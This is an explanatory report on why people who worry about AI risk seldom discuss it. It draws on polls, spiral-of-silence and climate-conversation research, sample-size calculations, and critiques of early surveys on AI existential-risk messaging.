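# What makes AI risk easier to discuss in everyday life: messengers, stories, plain language and participation

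## What would it mean for AI risk to be easier to discuss?

AI risk is the possible harm from artificial intelligence. It ranges from a cloned voice in a phone scam or the loss of an office job to a future in which people no longer control the systems they have built. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), produced with the help of more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories. Malicious use includes fraud, blackmail, fake intimate images, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions run from invented facts and faulty code to "loss of control", scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Systemic risks come from the spread of AI through society and include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own informed choices.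 The 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most advanced systems and leaves bias, privacy and copyright to other bodies, but many people also mean these when they say AI worries them.

Existential risk, the narrow, extreme part of this range, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes two competing accounts of AI's dangers, one about long-term threats to humanity and one about harms that already occur. A parent probably finds it harder to bring up human extinction than to complain about a homework chatbot, though both are conversations about AI risk. We may learn little about one of these conversations from a study that made the other easier.

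People who work on AI have also said that its risks can be hard to discuss. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of leading AI companies among the signatories. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers explained that they kept the statement short because "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and they hoped to "open up discussion".

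Since then, polls have found plenty of worry about AI. Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). More expected AI to affect society badly than well, and most thought it was advancing too quickly. But someone can hold both opinions for years without mentioning either to a colleague, so everyday talk has to be measured separately. Everyday talk here means informal conversation about AI risk among family, friends, colleagues or neighbours.

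### Five outcomes that studies confuse

Researchers who ask whether a message "works" may have any of five results in mind. Each calls for a different question.

| Outcome | A question that would measure it |
|---|---|
| Concern | How worried are you about AI, from 0 to 10? |
| Support for policy | Should the government regulate advanced AI? |
| Intention to talk | How likely are you to raise AI risk with a friend in the next month? |
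| Actual talk | In the past month, how often did you discuss AI risk, and with whom? |
| Comfort and quality of talk | Could you say what you thought, and what did you both understand afterwards? |

Concern here includes beliefs, such as a person's estimate of the chance of a catastrophe. It is the easiest of the five to measure, because a researcher can ask about it a minute after someone finishes an article.

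Intending to talk looks much closer to actually talking, and researchers often measure it instead. The protocol for *Effectiveness of tailored COVID-19 messages for vulnerable Australians*, a set of trials of health messages, states that intentions are commonly used in place of behaviour that can't be measured validly. *Deploying a Fotonovela to Combat Methamphetamine Abuse among South Africans*, a test of a photo-comic, measured whether readers meant to speak to a friend or relative about that person's drug habit separately from readers' own attitudes to the drug. That separation is sensible, but even a sincere intention to have an awkward conversation is easier to report than to carry out.

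Research on climate change offers a model for measuring how much people talk about AI risk. In *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’*, only 301 of 805 people (37%) reported discussing climate change in the past month. Democrats were more likely to have done so than Republicans (43.1% against 27.7%), while income and education made no significant difference. For *Closing the concern-action gap through relational climate conversations*, researchers asked climate activists separate questions about how often they had such conversations, in what settings, with which audiences and what stopped them from having more. The audience matters as well as the number, because talking with a sceptical relative is a different achievement from talking with fellow activists.

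Comfort is harder to observe, since people don't voice the opinions they are uncomfortable sharing. *Mapping the Spiral of Silence* (2025) addresses this problem in online communities. The spiral of silence is the theory that people who think they are in the minority speak less, which makes their view look even rarer. Existing posts would miss whatever members were afraid to post, so the researchers looked for topics that members agreed anyone should be allowed to raise but might not feel comfortable raising themselves. AI risk could well be such a topic in many offices and families, where people are allowed to bring it up but don't want to be the first.

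The quality of conversations matters too, because two people can talk at length and both come away wrong. *How peer conversations about HIV/AIDS media messages affect comprehension and beliefs* examines conversations among young South African women about deliberately puzzling health messages, and distinguishes what the women understood from what they thought they understood. The researchers note that most research on such discussions relies on surveys, and a survey that counts conversations cannot detect when people wrongly believe they understood.

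Strictly speaking, AI risk becomes easier to discuss when more people talk about it, or when people who already discuss it do so with less discomfort and better understanding. Greater concern or support for regulation may help bring this about, but neither is the same as easier discussion.

### From message to conversation, and where the chain breaks

Before a message leads to a conversation, someone has to come across it, understand it, believe it enough to be concerned, want to raise it with another person, and find the opportunity and courage to do so. *From Health Campaign to Interpersonal Communication* examines some of these steps in a Chinese campaign for the use of serving chopsticks at shared meals. People with more exposure to the campaign were more aware of the health issue, saw more risk and talked more with others. Knowledge of the campaign was also associated with talking about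 it. The link may run partly the other way, since people who already discuss hygiene at the table are more likely to notice a campaign about it.

Talking about a risk can also change what people believe about it. In *Discussing global warming leads to greater acceptance of climate science*, Goldberg, van der Linden and colleagues (2019) surveyed the same people twice, which let them look at the order of events. People who discussed global warming with friends and family learned influential facts, notably that scientists agree on its human cause, and that knowledge strengthened both their belief and their worry. Goldberg and colleagues found evidence of causation in both directions, so a study that stops at concern misses how conversation persuades people.

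Every step can fail. The people who most need a message may never see it, or may misread it. A reader may accept that AI could be catastrophic but feel little, or feel alarmed but assume that friends would laugh. Suppose that 60 of every 100 readers become more concerned, half of those decide to bring the subject up, and half of those actually do. The result is 15 conversations, some of which would have happened anyway. A message can also start a conversation without first changing anyone's mind, for instance because it is odd enough that people ask each other what it meant.

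The gap between deciding and doing is the best measured of these breaks. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) pools 47 experiments in which researchers strengthened people's intentions and then compared behaviour. Intentions changed by an average of d = 0.66, where d is the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations (the typical spread of individual answers). Behaviour changed by d = 0.36, a little over half as much. Conner and Norman (2022), in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*, add that strong intentions predict behaviour better, partly because they stay stable. A mild resolve to mention AI at dinner, formed at the end of an online questionnaire, is a very weak intention and may not lead to a conversation.

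### How many people a test of talk needs

To learn whether a message causes people to talk, a researcher has to know what would have happened without it. A control group, which does not receive the message, provides that comparison. Randomisation means assigning people to groups by chance; the UK government's *Guidance and resources for evaluating policy in government* recommends it for pilots. *How to run randomised controlled trials*, NFER's guide for schools, says the groups must be large enough for chance to even out their differences. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) defines preregistration as fixing the research questions and analysis plan before seeing the results, so that nobody can present a pattern found afterwards as a prediction. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages, so a rise from 20% to 23% is three percentage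 points, or a relative increase of 15%. Self-selection occurs when people choose whether to take part, which tends to fill a study with those who already care.

How large is large enough? Imagine that 20% of people in the control group discuss AI risk with someone in a given month, and that a good article raises this to 23%. The researcher wants a test at the 5% level, which means accepting a 5% chance of announcing an effect where there is none. The researcher also wants 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. A rule of thumb from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared Over D-squared*, gives the number of people in each group:

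n ≈ 16 p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the average of the two proportions and δ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the two requirements. A result is significant at the 5% level when the measured difference is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, where a standard error is the typical size of a chance fluctuation in that difference. For the measurement to reach this threshold four times in five, the true difference must be a further 0.84 standard errors out, or 2.8 in all. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is about √(2p(1 − p)/n). Setting δ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ². The product 2 × 2.8² is about 15.7, which Lehr rounds up to 16.

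With p = 0.215 and δ = 0.03, the top of the fraction is 16 × 0.215 × 0.785 = 2.70 and the bottom is 0.0009, which gives 3,000 people per group, or 6,000 altogether. One of Lehr's own examples, a difference between 35% and 45%, needs only 384 per group. Because δ is squared, halving the effect roughly quadruples the sample, so detecting a change in talk of one and a half points from an article would take nearly 12,000 people per group. *Power Tools for Epidemiologists*, a Columbia University guide to such calculations, advises treating the results as ballpark estimates with a wide range.

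Conversations are also harder to study because they take time to happen. Researchers have to ask participants about them weeks later, and some participants will have dropped out. If a quarter do, each group needs 4,000 people at the start. By contrast, a study can ask people to rate their concern from 0 to 10 and be over in ten minutes. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 2.5, detecting a one-point rise takes only 100 people per group by Lehr's formula for averages. This helps explain why early research on AI messages relied on such ratings.

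### What the first AI surveys measured

The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, ran some of the earliest surveys of this kind. In March 2023 it published *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, a summary of a paper by Alexia Georgiadis. The summary covers ten surveys of 50 people each, all American or Dutch residents recruited through Prolific, a website that supplies survey participants. Everyone in a survey answered the same questions before and after reading or watching the same item. The items included a CNN clip about Stephen Hawking's warnings, a video of Elon Musk, and articles from Vox, Salon and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

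Georgiadis measured "awareness" in two ways. In one, participants ranked the events that could cause human extinction within a century, and awareness counted as raised if AI moved up the list or appeared on it for the first time. By this measure, awareness rose in 26% to 64% of participants, depending on the item, and in 40% on average. In the other, participants estimated the percentage chance that AI would cause extinction in that period, and any increase counted as a gain. The average estimate rose from 13.5% before the item to 20.3% after it.

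Counting any increase as a rise in awareness is a weak measure. A participant who moved from 10% to 11% counted the same as one who moved from 10% to 80%, and participants whose numbers fell were grouped with those whose numbers stayed the same. People who answer a strange question twice will often give slightly different numbers, so even an article that persuaded nobody would appear to raise awareness in some readers. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary suggested using the average change instead, which lets rises and falls cancel out, and the Observatory replied that the full paper also reports averages. The ranking measure is also flawed, because someone who lists possible causes of extinction just after watching a film clip about AI ending the human race may write "AI" only because it is fresh in their mind.

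None of the ten surveys had a control group. The UK government's *Quality in policy impact evaluation* warns that before-and-after designs give a weak estimate of what would have happened anyway, and usually the lowest level of confidence that the intervention caused the change. The Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, seven more surveys of 50 Americans each in April 2023, shows how much answers can shift without researchers' involvement. Before seeing any item, about 6.9% of participants in the first round, in December 2022, named AI as a possible cause of extinction. In April, 12.3% did. The Observatory suggested that news coverage of ChatGPT was responsible, though the first round had also included Dutch participants and the second had not.

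The follow-up added a concern scale from 0 to 10, and average scores rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. In its comparison of outlets, an item from The Economist raised awareness in 52% of its audience, while two from Fox News did so in around 30%. The Observatory took this as a sign that trusted outlets work better. But the groups had 50 people each, and by Lehr's formula a reliable test of a 22-point gap needs about 80 per group.

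The surveys have a more basic limit as evidence about everyday talk, which is that they contained no question about it. Participants could not have usefully answered one, because they filled in the second questionnaire straight after the news clip, before they had time to speak to anyone. Even if the Observatory had waited a month and added a control group of the same size, 50 people in each group would have been enough to detect only a large rise, such as from 20% to about 47%, which one clip is unlikely to achieve. The organisation acknowledged that it had looked only at short-term effects and relied on self-reports, and it recommended collecting data on behaviour in future work.

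Readers of the first summary argued about whether it had measured the right thing. One, who was planning a similar project, did not want to count success as more people with "a new nightmare to stress them out". Someone replied in the Observatory's defence that people have a right to know and can handle the emotion. Another suggestion was to ask whether society should fund research into safer AI, which would have measured policy support instead of belief.

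Later work has mostly kept to those two outcomes. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute explanation of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). Afterwards, 52% were moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks, and 56% were moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey at a Harvard book talk on March 11, 2026, about perceived risk, confidence and how much priority reducing the risk deserved. The audience had chosen to attend, so its answers are a poor guide to the views of people who would never have gone. An experiment with 1,200 Americans came closer to measuring conversation. It asked readers of short articles how likely they were to start a conversation about AI risk in the next six months, but this measured only their intentions.

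## Why do people who worry about AI say little about it?

According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of US adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Just over half expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 40% of US adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and only 16% a positive one. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that 38% of adults saw more risks than benefits in AI in June 2026, up from 25% in August 2024.

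A person can tell a pollster they are "somewhat concerned" that something could happen without having thought about it all week. People also tend to see AI as a greater risk to society than to themselves. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) asked 2,519 US adults in October 2025 how risky AI would be. While 48.6% called it very or extremely risky for society, only 24.1% said so for themselves. Someone who expects the harm to fall mostly on others may have no personal story to tell about it.

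### How much do people actually talk about it?

No large survey seems to have asked a representative sample of people how often they discuss AI's risks with friends or family. Quinnipiac asked about concern, trust and regulation, Pew about expectations and the use of chatbots, and Eom and colleagues about risks, benefits and support for research. It is therefore partly an assumption that worried people say little. Any figure from before September 2026, when talk of AI risk surged, would also be out of date.

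People can talk about AI at length, for example about homework or a funny fake video, without mentioning what frightens them about it. AI in general is not a taboo subject. In a poll of 2,000 US adults by Talker Research (2026), 54% said they were tired of hearing about it. Pew Research Center's *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) puts the share who have heard or read a lot about AI at 48%, up from 26% in 2022.

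Climate researchers have asked how often people share their opinions about climate change, a question missing from polling on AI. The University of Bath's *How to talk to your friends about climate action* (2025) cites a survey of 2,796 British adults in which 56% said they rarely or never did so in daily life, and only one in ten did so regularly. Pollsters could readily ask the same question about AI.

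A simple explanation for the silence is that many people worry only a little. *Breaking the climate silence* (Orr, Borth and colleagues, 2025) used three waves of a national US survey and found that worry predicts how often people discuss global warming with family and friends. Katy Wright and Sarah Irwin of the University of Leeds describe a similar pattern in the British Sociological Association's *(Why) do people self-silence?*. Most of the very concerned people in their survey said they talked about climate change quite often or very often, while most of the fairly concerned did so only "every now and again". If AI is similar, many of the less concerned 35% in Quinnipiac's poll seldom mention it because they seldom think about it. A survey that asked people how much they worry about AI and how often they discuss it would test this. If the very concerned 38% talked about it every week,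 there would be much less silence to explain.

### Thinking that few others agree

The best-known theory of why people keep their opinions to themselves is the spiral of silence, which the German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann proposed in 1974. According to the theory, people fear isolation, so they watch others for signs of which opinions are common and keep quiet if their own seems rare. Noelle-Neumann had controversial, morally charged subjects in mind.

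People are more likely to express a political opinion when they think others share it, but the effect is mostly small. *The "Spiral of Silence" Revisited* (Matthes, Knoll and von Sikorski, 2018) pooled 66 studies with more than 27,000 participants. It found a correlation of .10 between how much support people thought their opinions had and whether they expressed them, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If 100 people think most others agree with them, 100 think the opposite, and half of the 200 speak up, a correlation of .10 would mean that 55 of the first group speak up and 45 of the second.

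The largest effect, .34, was for people talking to family, friends or neighbours about "obtrusive" issues, meaning those that people meet in their own lives. In the same imaginary group, 67 of the first hundred would speak, compared with 33 of the second. For AI, this suggests that feeling outnumbered should silence talk at home about things like a threatened job or a child's chatbot more than talk about extinction, which nobody has experienced.

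Most of this research surveys people only once, which makes it hard to tell whether feeling supported leads people to speak or speaking leads them to discover support. Matthes, in *Observing the „spiral“ in the spiral of silence*, notes that few studies had followed the process over time, and does so with three rounds of interviews about unemployment. As people's sense of the majority view changed, their willingness to voice a view changed too. A test for AI would need the same design, asking the same people several months apart what they think, what they believe their friends think, and whether they have said anything.

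The theory is hard to apply to AI. If nearly three-quarters of Americans share the worry, worried people are in the majority and should feel free to speak, unless they wrongly think they are in the minority. Psychologists call this mistake pluralistic ignorance, in which most people hold a view but think that most others do not.

In *Climate of silence*, Geiger and Swim (2016) looked for this mistake among students at Pennsylvania State University. Most students in their pilot surveys leaned towards concern about climate change, but only 30% of the 89 they asked knew this. In the first main study, 305 students who did not doubt climate change imagined working on a group project in the library when the conversation turned to the weather. They rated how likely they would be to bring up climate change, from −2 (very unlikely) to 2 (very likely). Students who knew that most of their fellow students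 were concerned averaged −0.23, while those who thought most were doubtful averaged −0.85.

The gap supports the theory, but both averages are below zero, so even students who judged their peers correctly were, on average, slightly unlikely to raise the subject. Beliefs about others' opinions accounted for only about 3% of the variation in the answers, and students' beliefs about the American public made no difference.

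In a second study, Geiger and Swim changed what students believed about other people's opinions. Groups of students, 194 in all, gave their opinions on climate change with electronic clickers in a classroom. They then saw a fake graph of the answers, which showed either that most of the room was concerned or that most was not. Next, they were told they were about to discuss climate change in small groups, and rated how willing they were. Concerned students were more willing when they believed the room agreed with them, and doubters were more willing when they believed it did not. Telling some groups that concern was rising and others that it was falling had no effect, which counts against the idea that people speak up more when they feel opinion moving their way.

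Both studies measured willingness to talk rather than actual conversation, although the students in the second, who were undergraduates at one American university, knew that a discussion would follow. The misjudgement itself is widespread, however. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025) surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries and found that people underestimated how many others share their belief in human-caused climate change. Its lead researcher explains in the Association for Psychological Science's *Pro-Climate Sentiments Are More Common Than You Think* that silence makes it look as if others don't care, which keeps people silent.

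Nobody seems to have published an equivalent study of worry about AI. It would need only two questions: how concerned are you, and how many of your colleagues (or relatives, or neighbours) do you think are concerned? If the average guess fell well below the true share, that would be pluralistic ignorance. The nearest evidence is about using AI. KQED's *Is Everyone Using AI?* describes an anonymous survey of 338 University of Chicago undergraduates, in which 60% said they used AI tools, and warns that students may not report their own use accurately. People who hide their AI use could easily misjudge how much others use it, but it doesn't follow that they also misjudge one another's fears.

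People may well misjudge their neighbours' views on AI because, unlike on many subjects, they can't guess them from their neighbours' politics. Eom and colleagues found that 84% of Republicans, 85% of Democrats and 87% of independents thought AI at least somewhat risky for society. This agreement could also make AI safer to discuss, since a person's view of it does not yet signal party loyalty.

Publishing poll results might help less than it seems. In Geiger and Swim's first study, the views that mattered were those of fellow students, so an accountant who learns that 73% of Americans are concerned may still wonder what the other people in the office think. Accurate numbers can also discourage people from speaking. Only 30% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated. Someone who held that opinion and assumed most people shared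 it might speak less after reading the poll.

### Doubting that one knows enough

Geiger and Swim asked students how warm (friendly, likeable, nice) and how competent (intelligent, responsible, level-headed) they expected to seem if they talked about climate change. In the first study, students who thought their peers were doubtful expected to seem less competent than students who thought their peers were concerned, by 0.46 to 0.81 on the same scale from −2 to 2. This expectation statistically explained part of their reluctance to talk, but expecting to seem less warm did not. The second study gave the same result, although the estimate for concerned students was only just statistically significant.

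Geiger and Swim suggest that people stay silent about climate change because they fear looking ignorant on a scientific subject, whereas earlier research found that people stay silent about sexist remarks, for example, to avoid being disliked. AI is at least as technical as climate change, and many people have reason to doubt their grasp of it. In Pew's 2026 survey, only 18% of adults were extremely or very confident in their ability to use a chatbot, and about half did not use one. When Eom and colleagues asked people whether they knew what it means for AI to "hallucinate" (make things up), about 40% agreed that they did and 38% disagreed. In an earlier survey of 5,023 adults by Pew Research Center (2025), between 16% and 20% were not sure whether AI would improve or damage various human skills.

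AI use is only an indirect measure of whether people feel able to discuss the risks. Someone can use a chatbot every day without being able to explain why a scientist would fear one, and someone who has never used one may have firm opinions about layoffs. If doubt about competence holds people back, then among equally worried people the less confident should talk less. Education could serve as a rough measure of confidence because worry barely differs by education, with 48.3% of people with a high school education or less and 48.1% of those with a four-year degree thinking AI very or extremely risky for society. But *‘They Talk about the Weather, but No One Does Anything about It’* found that education made no significant difference to who discussed climate change, which 37% of people had done in the past month. It would be better to ask people directly whether they could answer a sceptical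 friend's questions, or to give a random half of a group some practice at answering them and see a month later who had raised the subject.

### Fear of seeming strange, or of spoiling the evening

Geiger and Swim also asked students whether they expected to come across as alarmists or complainers. Neither these expectations nor the expectation of being disliked was linked to what the students thought others believed. Such fears may still matter in families. One study described an imaginary study group, and the other a single class discussion with people the students might never meet again. Geiger and Swim say that being disliked may matter more when people expect to see each other often.

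Wright and Irwin used a survey and interviews to study how climate change comes up among friends and relatives, concentrating on the people who were most concerned. These people spoke freely with like-minded friends but held back with others to avoid seeming "preachy" or boring. One said of a friend, "I'd rather keep her as a friend and shut up about these things". Another had stopped mentioning the subject in front of their son because they felt he did not need "doom and gloom".

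Unlike the students, who were protecting their own standing, the parent kept quiet to protect someone else's mood. The parent also has no misunderstanding to correct, so telling them that most people worry about the climate, or helping them explain the science, would not get them to raise the subject at dinner. A parent who expects AI to take over office work might stay silent for the same reason if their daughter is about to start an accounting course.

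Wright and Irwin also found that even politically active people kept their talk with less concerned friends to small matters, such as shampoo bars and recycled toilet roll. People who fear losing control of AI may likewise complain only about a chatbot's silly mistakes. A survey that only counts conversations could record this as talk about AI risk, so surveys would also need to ask what people said.

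*Mapping the Spiral of Silence* avoided asking people to recall when they last kept quiet, because people forget such moments or describe them in a flattering way. A survey about AI could instead name particular listeners, such as a parent, a manager or an old friend, and ask how comfortable the person would be telling each of them about the same worry. If people were at ease with their friends but not their children, the likely obstacle would be reluctance to spread gloom. If they were uneasy only with a manager, that would point to concern about reputation. People may also keep quiet about extinction because, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues, they avoid thoughts of death.

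### What campaigners say, and how it holds up

PauseAI, a group that wants to pause the development of the most powerful AI, gives several explanations in *The difficult psychology of existential risk*. People often laugh when they first hear about the subject, as happened on camera when it first came up at the White House, and the laughter discourages the next person from raising it. Professionals also fear for their reputations. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune as saying that it was "almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". It adds that opponents have called people who work on AI safety cultists and racists, and that the arguments are technical, so politicians who might get them wrong would rather avoid them.

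PauseAI's point about technical arguments fits Geiger and Swim's results well. So does the fear that people will "think you are crazy", because level-headedness was one of the qualities in their competence ratings. The rest of the account has less support. PauseAI offers no data for its claim that most people initially respond with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and much of the account describes 2023. In 2026 the claim is hard to reconcile with a poll in which only 25% were unconcerned, although people may speak more freely to a pollster than in company. Most of PauseAI's examples also involve scientists and politicians, who have more to lose from one awkward remark than a neighbour does. PauseAI also attributes disbelief to coping mechanisms, which largely overlooks people who have heard the argument and think it is wrong.

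Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky, puts some of the blame on the speakers. In a 2025 essay, he argued that listeners are very good at picking up social cues, so they tend to treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful when the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take the threat seriously when the speaker treats it as obvious and serious. He therefore advises worried people to say plainly and politely what worries them, rather than substitute a milder fear they think will be better received.

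Soares supports this mainly with experience. At one dinner with an elected official, the other guests had been urged to speak frankly but suggested only that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official answered that self-improving AI might wipe everyone out, and that this could start within three years. Soares also notes that about seven national security professionals were asked to endorse the book, and five gave strong praise. Soares admits that the evidence is filtered, since most elected officials declined to comment in public and few celebrities replied.

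Other people who worry about AI objected. One argued that the dinner showed what the official already believed, so it was evidence about which fears are well received, not about how to express them. Another said officials have become more receptive because AI has become more capable, regardless of anyone's tone. A third agreed that it helps not to seem ashamed, but thought it a mistake to treat a belief as obvious when the listener doesn't find it obvious. Soares accepted that speakers should consider what the listener believes, and said that nobody should feign certainty. Another objection was that someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% cannot honestly sound like someone who puts it at 90%. Soares answered that both can say with confidence that the race to build such systems is reckless. One critic thought some ways of stopping the race could make matters worse, and so could not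 honestly call for a stop without qualification.

Geiger and Swim show that people hold back from discussing climate change when they expect to look incompetent, but they did not test whether listeners think less of a hesitant speaker. A direct test would be cheap. An actor could record the same two-minute warning twice, once apologetically and once matter-of-factly, and listeners randomly assigned to one version could rate how seriously they took it. By Lehr's formula, detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations would take about 180 listeners per version. Testing whether they later repeated the warning to anyone would take far more listeners.

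Confidence would also do little to help Wright and Irwin's interviewees, who were already sure of their opinions and kept quiet to protect a friendship. Soares suggests asking a dismissive listener what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies do not, which might win an argument but is unlikely to go well with a relative. A more useful observation, from another of the replies, is that Soares's own examples of good phrasing nearly all begin with "I", as in "I don't think humanity should be doing it", and so leave the other person free to disagree.

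## What has got people talking about other uncomfortable risks?

An antismoking advertisement on television can persuade a smoker to quit, or it can prompt the smoker's sister to raise the subject over lunch. In *Interpersonal communication as an indirect pathway*, Van den Putte, Yzer and colleagues (2011) describe how people in such conversations can influence one another and pass the message on. The researchers followed 1,079 smokers through three rounds of surveys and found that antismoking campaigns and news coverage affected quitting indirectly, through conversation.

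*The effects of five public information campaigns* (2020) reports that conversation also mattered in Dutch campaigns, with a direct effect on the outcome in 17 of 23 statistical models. Radio advertising worked through conversation in only ten of the models, television in nine and online banners in eight. Much of the useful conversation therefore probably began for reasons other than the advertising.

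A meta-analysis combined 28 studies of health campaigns, with 138,898 participants in total. The odds of the outcome a campaign wanted were 1.28 times as high among people who talked as among those who didn't. If half of the people who kept quiet had a health check, for example, about 56% of those who talked would have one. The difference varied with the health topic and with whom people talked to. But the analysis did not examine how much of this talk the campaigns had prompted. People who already mean to quit smoking are also more likely to talk about quitting, so part of the difference may reflect who talks rather than an effect of talking.

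Those studies mostly measure how conversation affects health. One of the few direct measures of what prompts conversation comes from American high schools, where 1,241 students at 49 schools filled in questionnaires before and after an assembly that presented climate science as entertainment. Among the 1,021 who answered again within five days, the share who had talked about climate change with their parents the day before the questionnaire rose from 7% to 17%, and the share who had talked about it with friends rose from 9% to 22%. Even among students who had doubted or dismissed climate change before the assembly, the share who had talked with their parents rose from 4% to 14%.

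The increase seems to have faded within days. Among another 170 students, who answered six days or more after the assembly, 7% had talked with their parents the day before, up from 5%, and 12% with friends, up from 10%. Changes this small could be chance. By Lehr's formula, 170 students would probably have been enough to detect a rise as large as the first week's. Their self-efficacy (people's belief that they are able to do something) was still up by as much as the other students'. The early rise is also uncertain, because for some students "yesterday" may have been the day of the assembly itself, and the researchers had no comparison group that missed it.

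### A weak loop between talking and believing

Goldberg and colleagues found a two-way link between discussing global warming and accepting the science, which works more slowly. They surveyed 1,263 US adults in February and March 2015, and 905 of them again about seven months later. Both times they asked how often people discussed global warming with family and friends, from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and what percentage of climate scientists people thought accepted human-caused warming. They used each answer from the first survey to predict the other answer in the second, allowing for the person's original answer to that question.

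People who talked one standard deviation more than average in the first survey estimated scientific agreement to be 0.08 standard deviations higher in the second, other things being equal. People whose first estimates were one standard deviation above average later talked 0.10 standard deviations more.

The feedback loop that Goldberg and colleagues describe would weaken with each cycle, judging by their figures. Multiplying 0.08 by 0.10 gives 0.008, so an extra standard deviation of talk would lead, through beliefs about scientists, to less than a hundredth of a standard deviation more talk some fourteen months later. The true effects could be larger, because a four-point question measures conversation crudely. They could also be smaller, because nobody assigned people to talk. Someone who follows environmental news closely may both discuss it more and learn what scientists think, without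 either causing the other.

### Teaching aquarium staff to raise the subject

Staff at US aquariums once avoided talking about climate change. According to the FrameWorks Institute, which researches how to explain social issues, the subject seemed too divisive and depressing for families on a day out. John Fraser, a researcher who helped evaluate the effort to change this, said in a STEM for All online discussion (2017) that the biggest obstacle was educators' belief that visitors weren't interested.

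*Climate Change Education at Nature-Based Museums* (Swim, Geiger and colleagues, 2017) describes training that a national network led by the New England Aquarium introduced in 2011. Each institution sent two educators to three workshops over six months, with weekly assignments in between. Participants learned to open with a value that visitors would share, explain the science with a simple metaphor, and encourage discussion of what a community could do. For example, they described carbon dioxide as a "heat-trapping blanket", a phrase visitors could remember and repeat. The organisers wanted visitors to be able to talk about climate change after they left, because they saw these conversations as groundwork for local action.

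To test the training, researchers surveyed 7,285 visitors at 1,101 presentations in 117 institutions, some given before the presenters took the training and some after. *Catalyzing Public Engagement With Climate Change Through Informal Science Learning Centers* (2017) reports that audiences after the training understood climate change better, felt more hope and had stronger intentions to join in community action. The improvement seemed to come from presenters discussing climate change more and explaining it better. This is good evidence about presentations, but the study did not measure whether anyone mentioned climate change at home.

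Swim and colleagues surveyed 1,169 adults nationally in 2014 and 1,426 in 2016. They compared people who had visited an institution with trained staff in the past year, people who had visited one without, and people who had visited neither. The first group averaged 0.23 on a scale of hope about being able to discuss climate change, where zero is neutral, while the other two averaged −0.21 and −0.22. The first two groups differed far less in what they knew, scoring 58% and 55% on a quiz, against 45% for people who had visited neither. Visitors to institutions with trained staff may have gained confidence more from watching someone talk about the subject calmly than from learning extra facts, and Swim and colleagues also suggest that educators act as role models.

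The surveys included conversations with friends and family only as one of five items in a civic behaviour score that also covered voting and donating. Visitors to institutions with trained staff had the highest scores, but this doesn't establish that they talked more. They were also younger and more liberal than other visitors. The differences in scores remained after adjusting for such characteristics and for concern about the environment, but families who choose an aquarium with a strong climate programme may already have been more talkative.

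### Confidence makes people willing, but do they talk?

These studies are consistent with the idea that people talk about an uncomfortable risk when they feel able to explain it and expect others to listen sympathetically. Geiger and Swim found support for the second condition. When they corrected students' pluralistic ignorance (mistaken beliefs about what their peers thought), the concerned students became more willing to speak.

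People tend to expect a worse reception than they get. In a study by Geiger, Swim and Mallett, 192 university students predicted how uncomfortable a seven-minute small-group conversation about climate change would be, then had one. It was less uncomfortable than they had predicted. Students who predicted more discomfort had also been less willing to talk, so overestimating it may keep people from having these conversations.

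Practice seems to reduce the discomfort people expect from these discussions. In another of the three studies in *Experience Matters* (Geiger, Swim and colleagues, 2023), students took part in a 90-minute discussion of either climate change or racism, and completed surveys two weeks before and two weeks after. Afterwards they expected less discomfort in discussing the same subject again, especially if they had rarely discussed it before. Their greater confidence in their ability to discuss it statistically explained the change. However, the outcome was again the discomfort students expected, not whether they talked about the subject more.

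Dayton, Scherkoske and colleagues tested whether greater confidence leads people to talk more in a randomised trial, *Evaluation of online training to promote peer diffusion of climate change activism*. They built on an experiment in which people already concerned about climate change watched three short aquarium videos about its causes and solutions. Learning about the subject made viewers more willing to discuss it, apparently by making them feel more able to. In August 2022 Dayton and colleagues gave some US adults a short online course on talking to friends and family about climate activism, such as voting, donating or writing to officials. Participants watched short videos, answered comprehension questions and finished by planning their next conversation. A control group spent the same time on a course about promoting COVID-19 vaccination.

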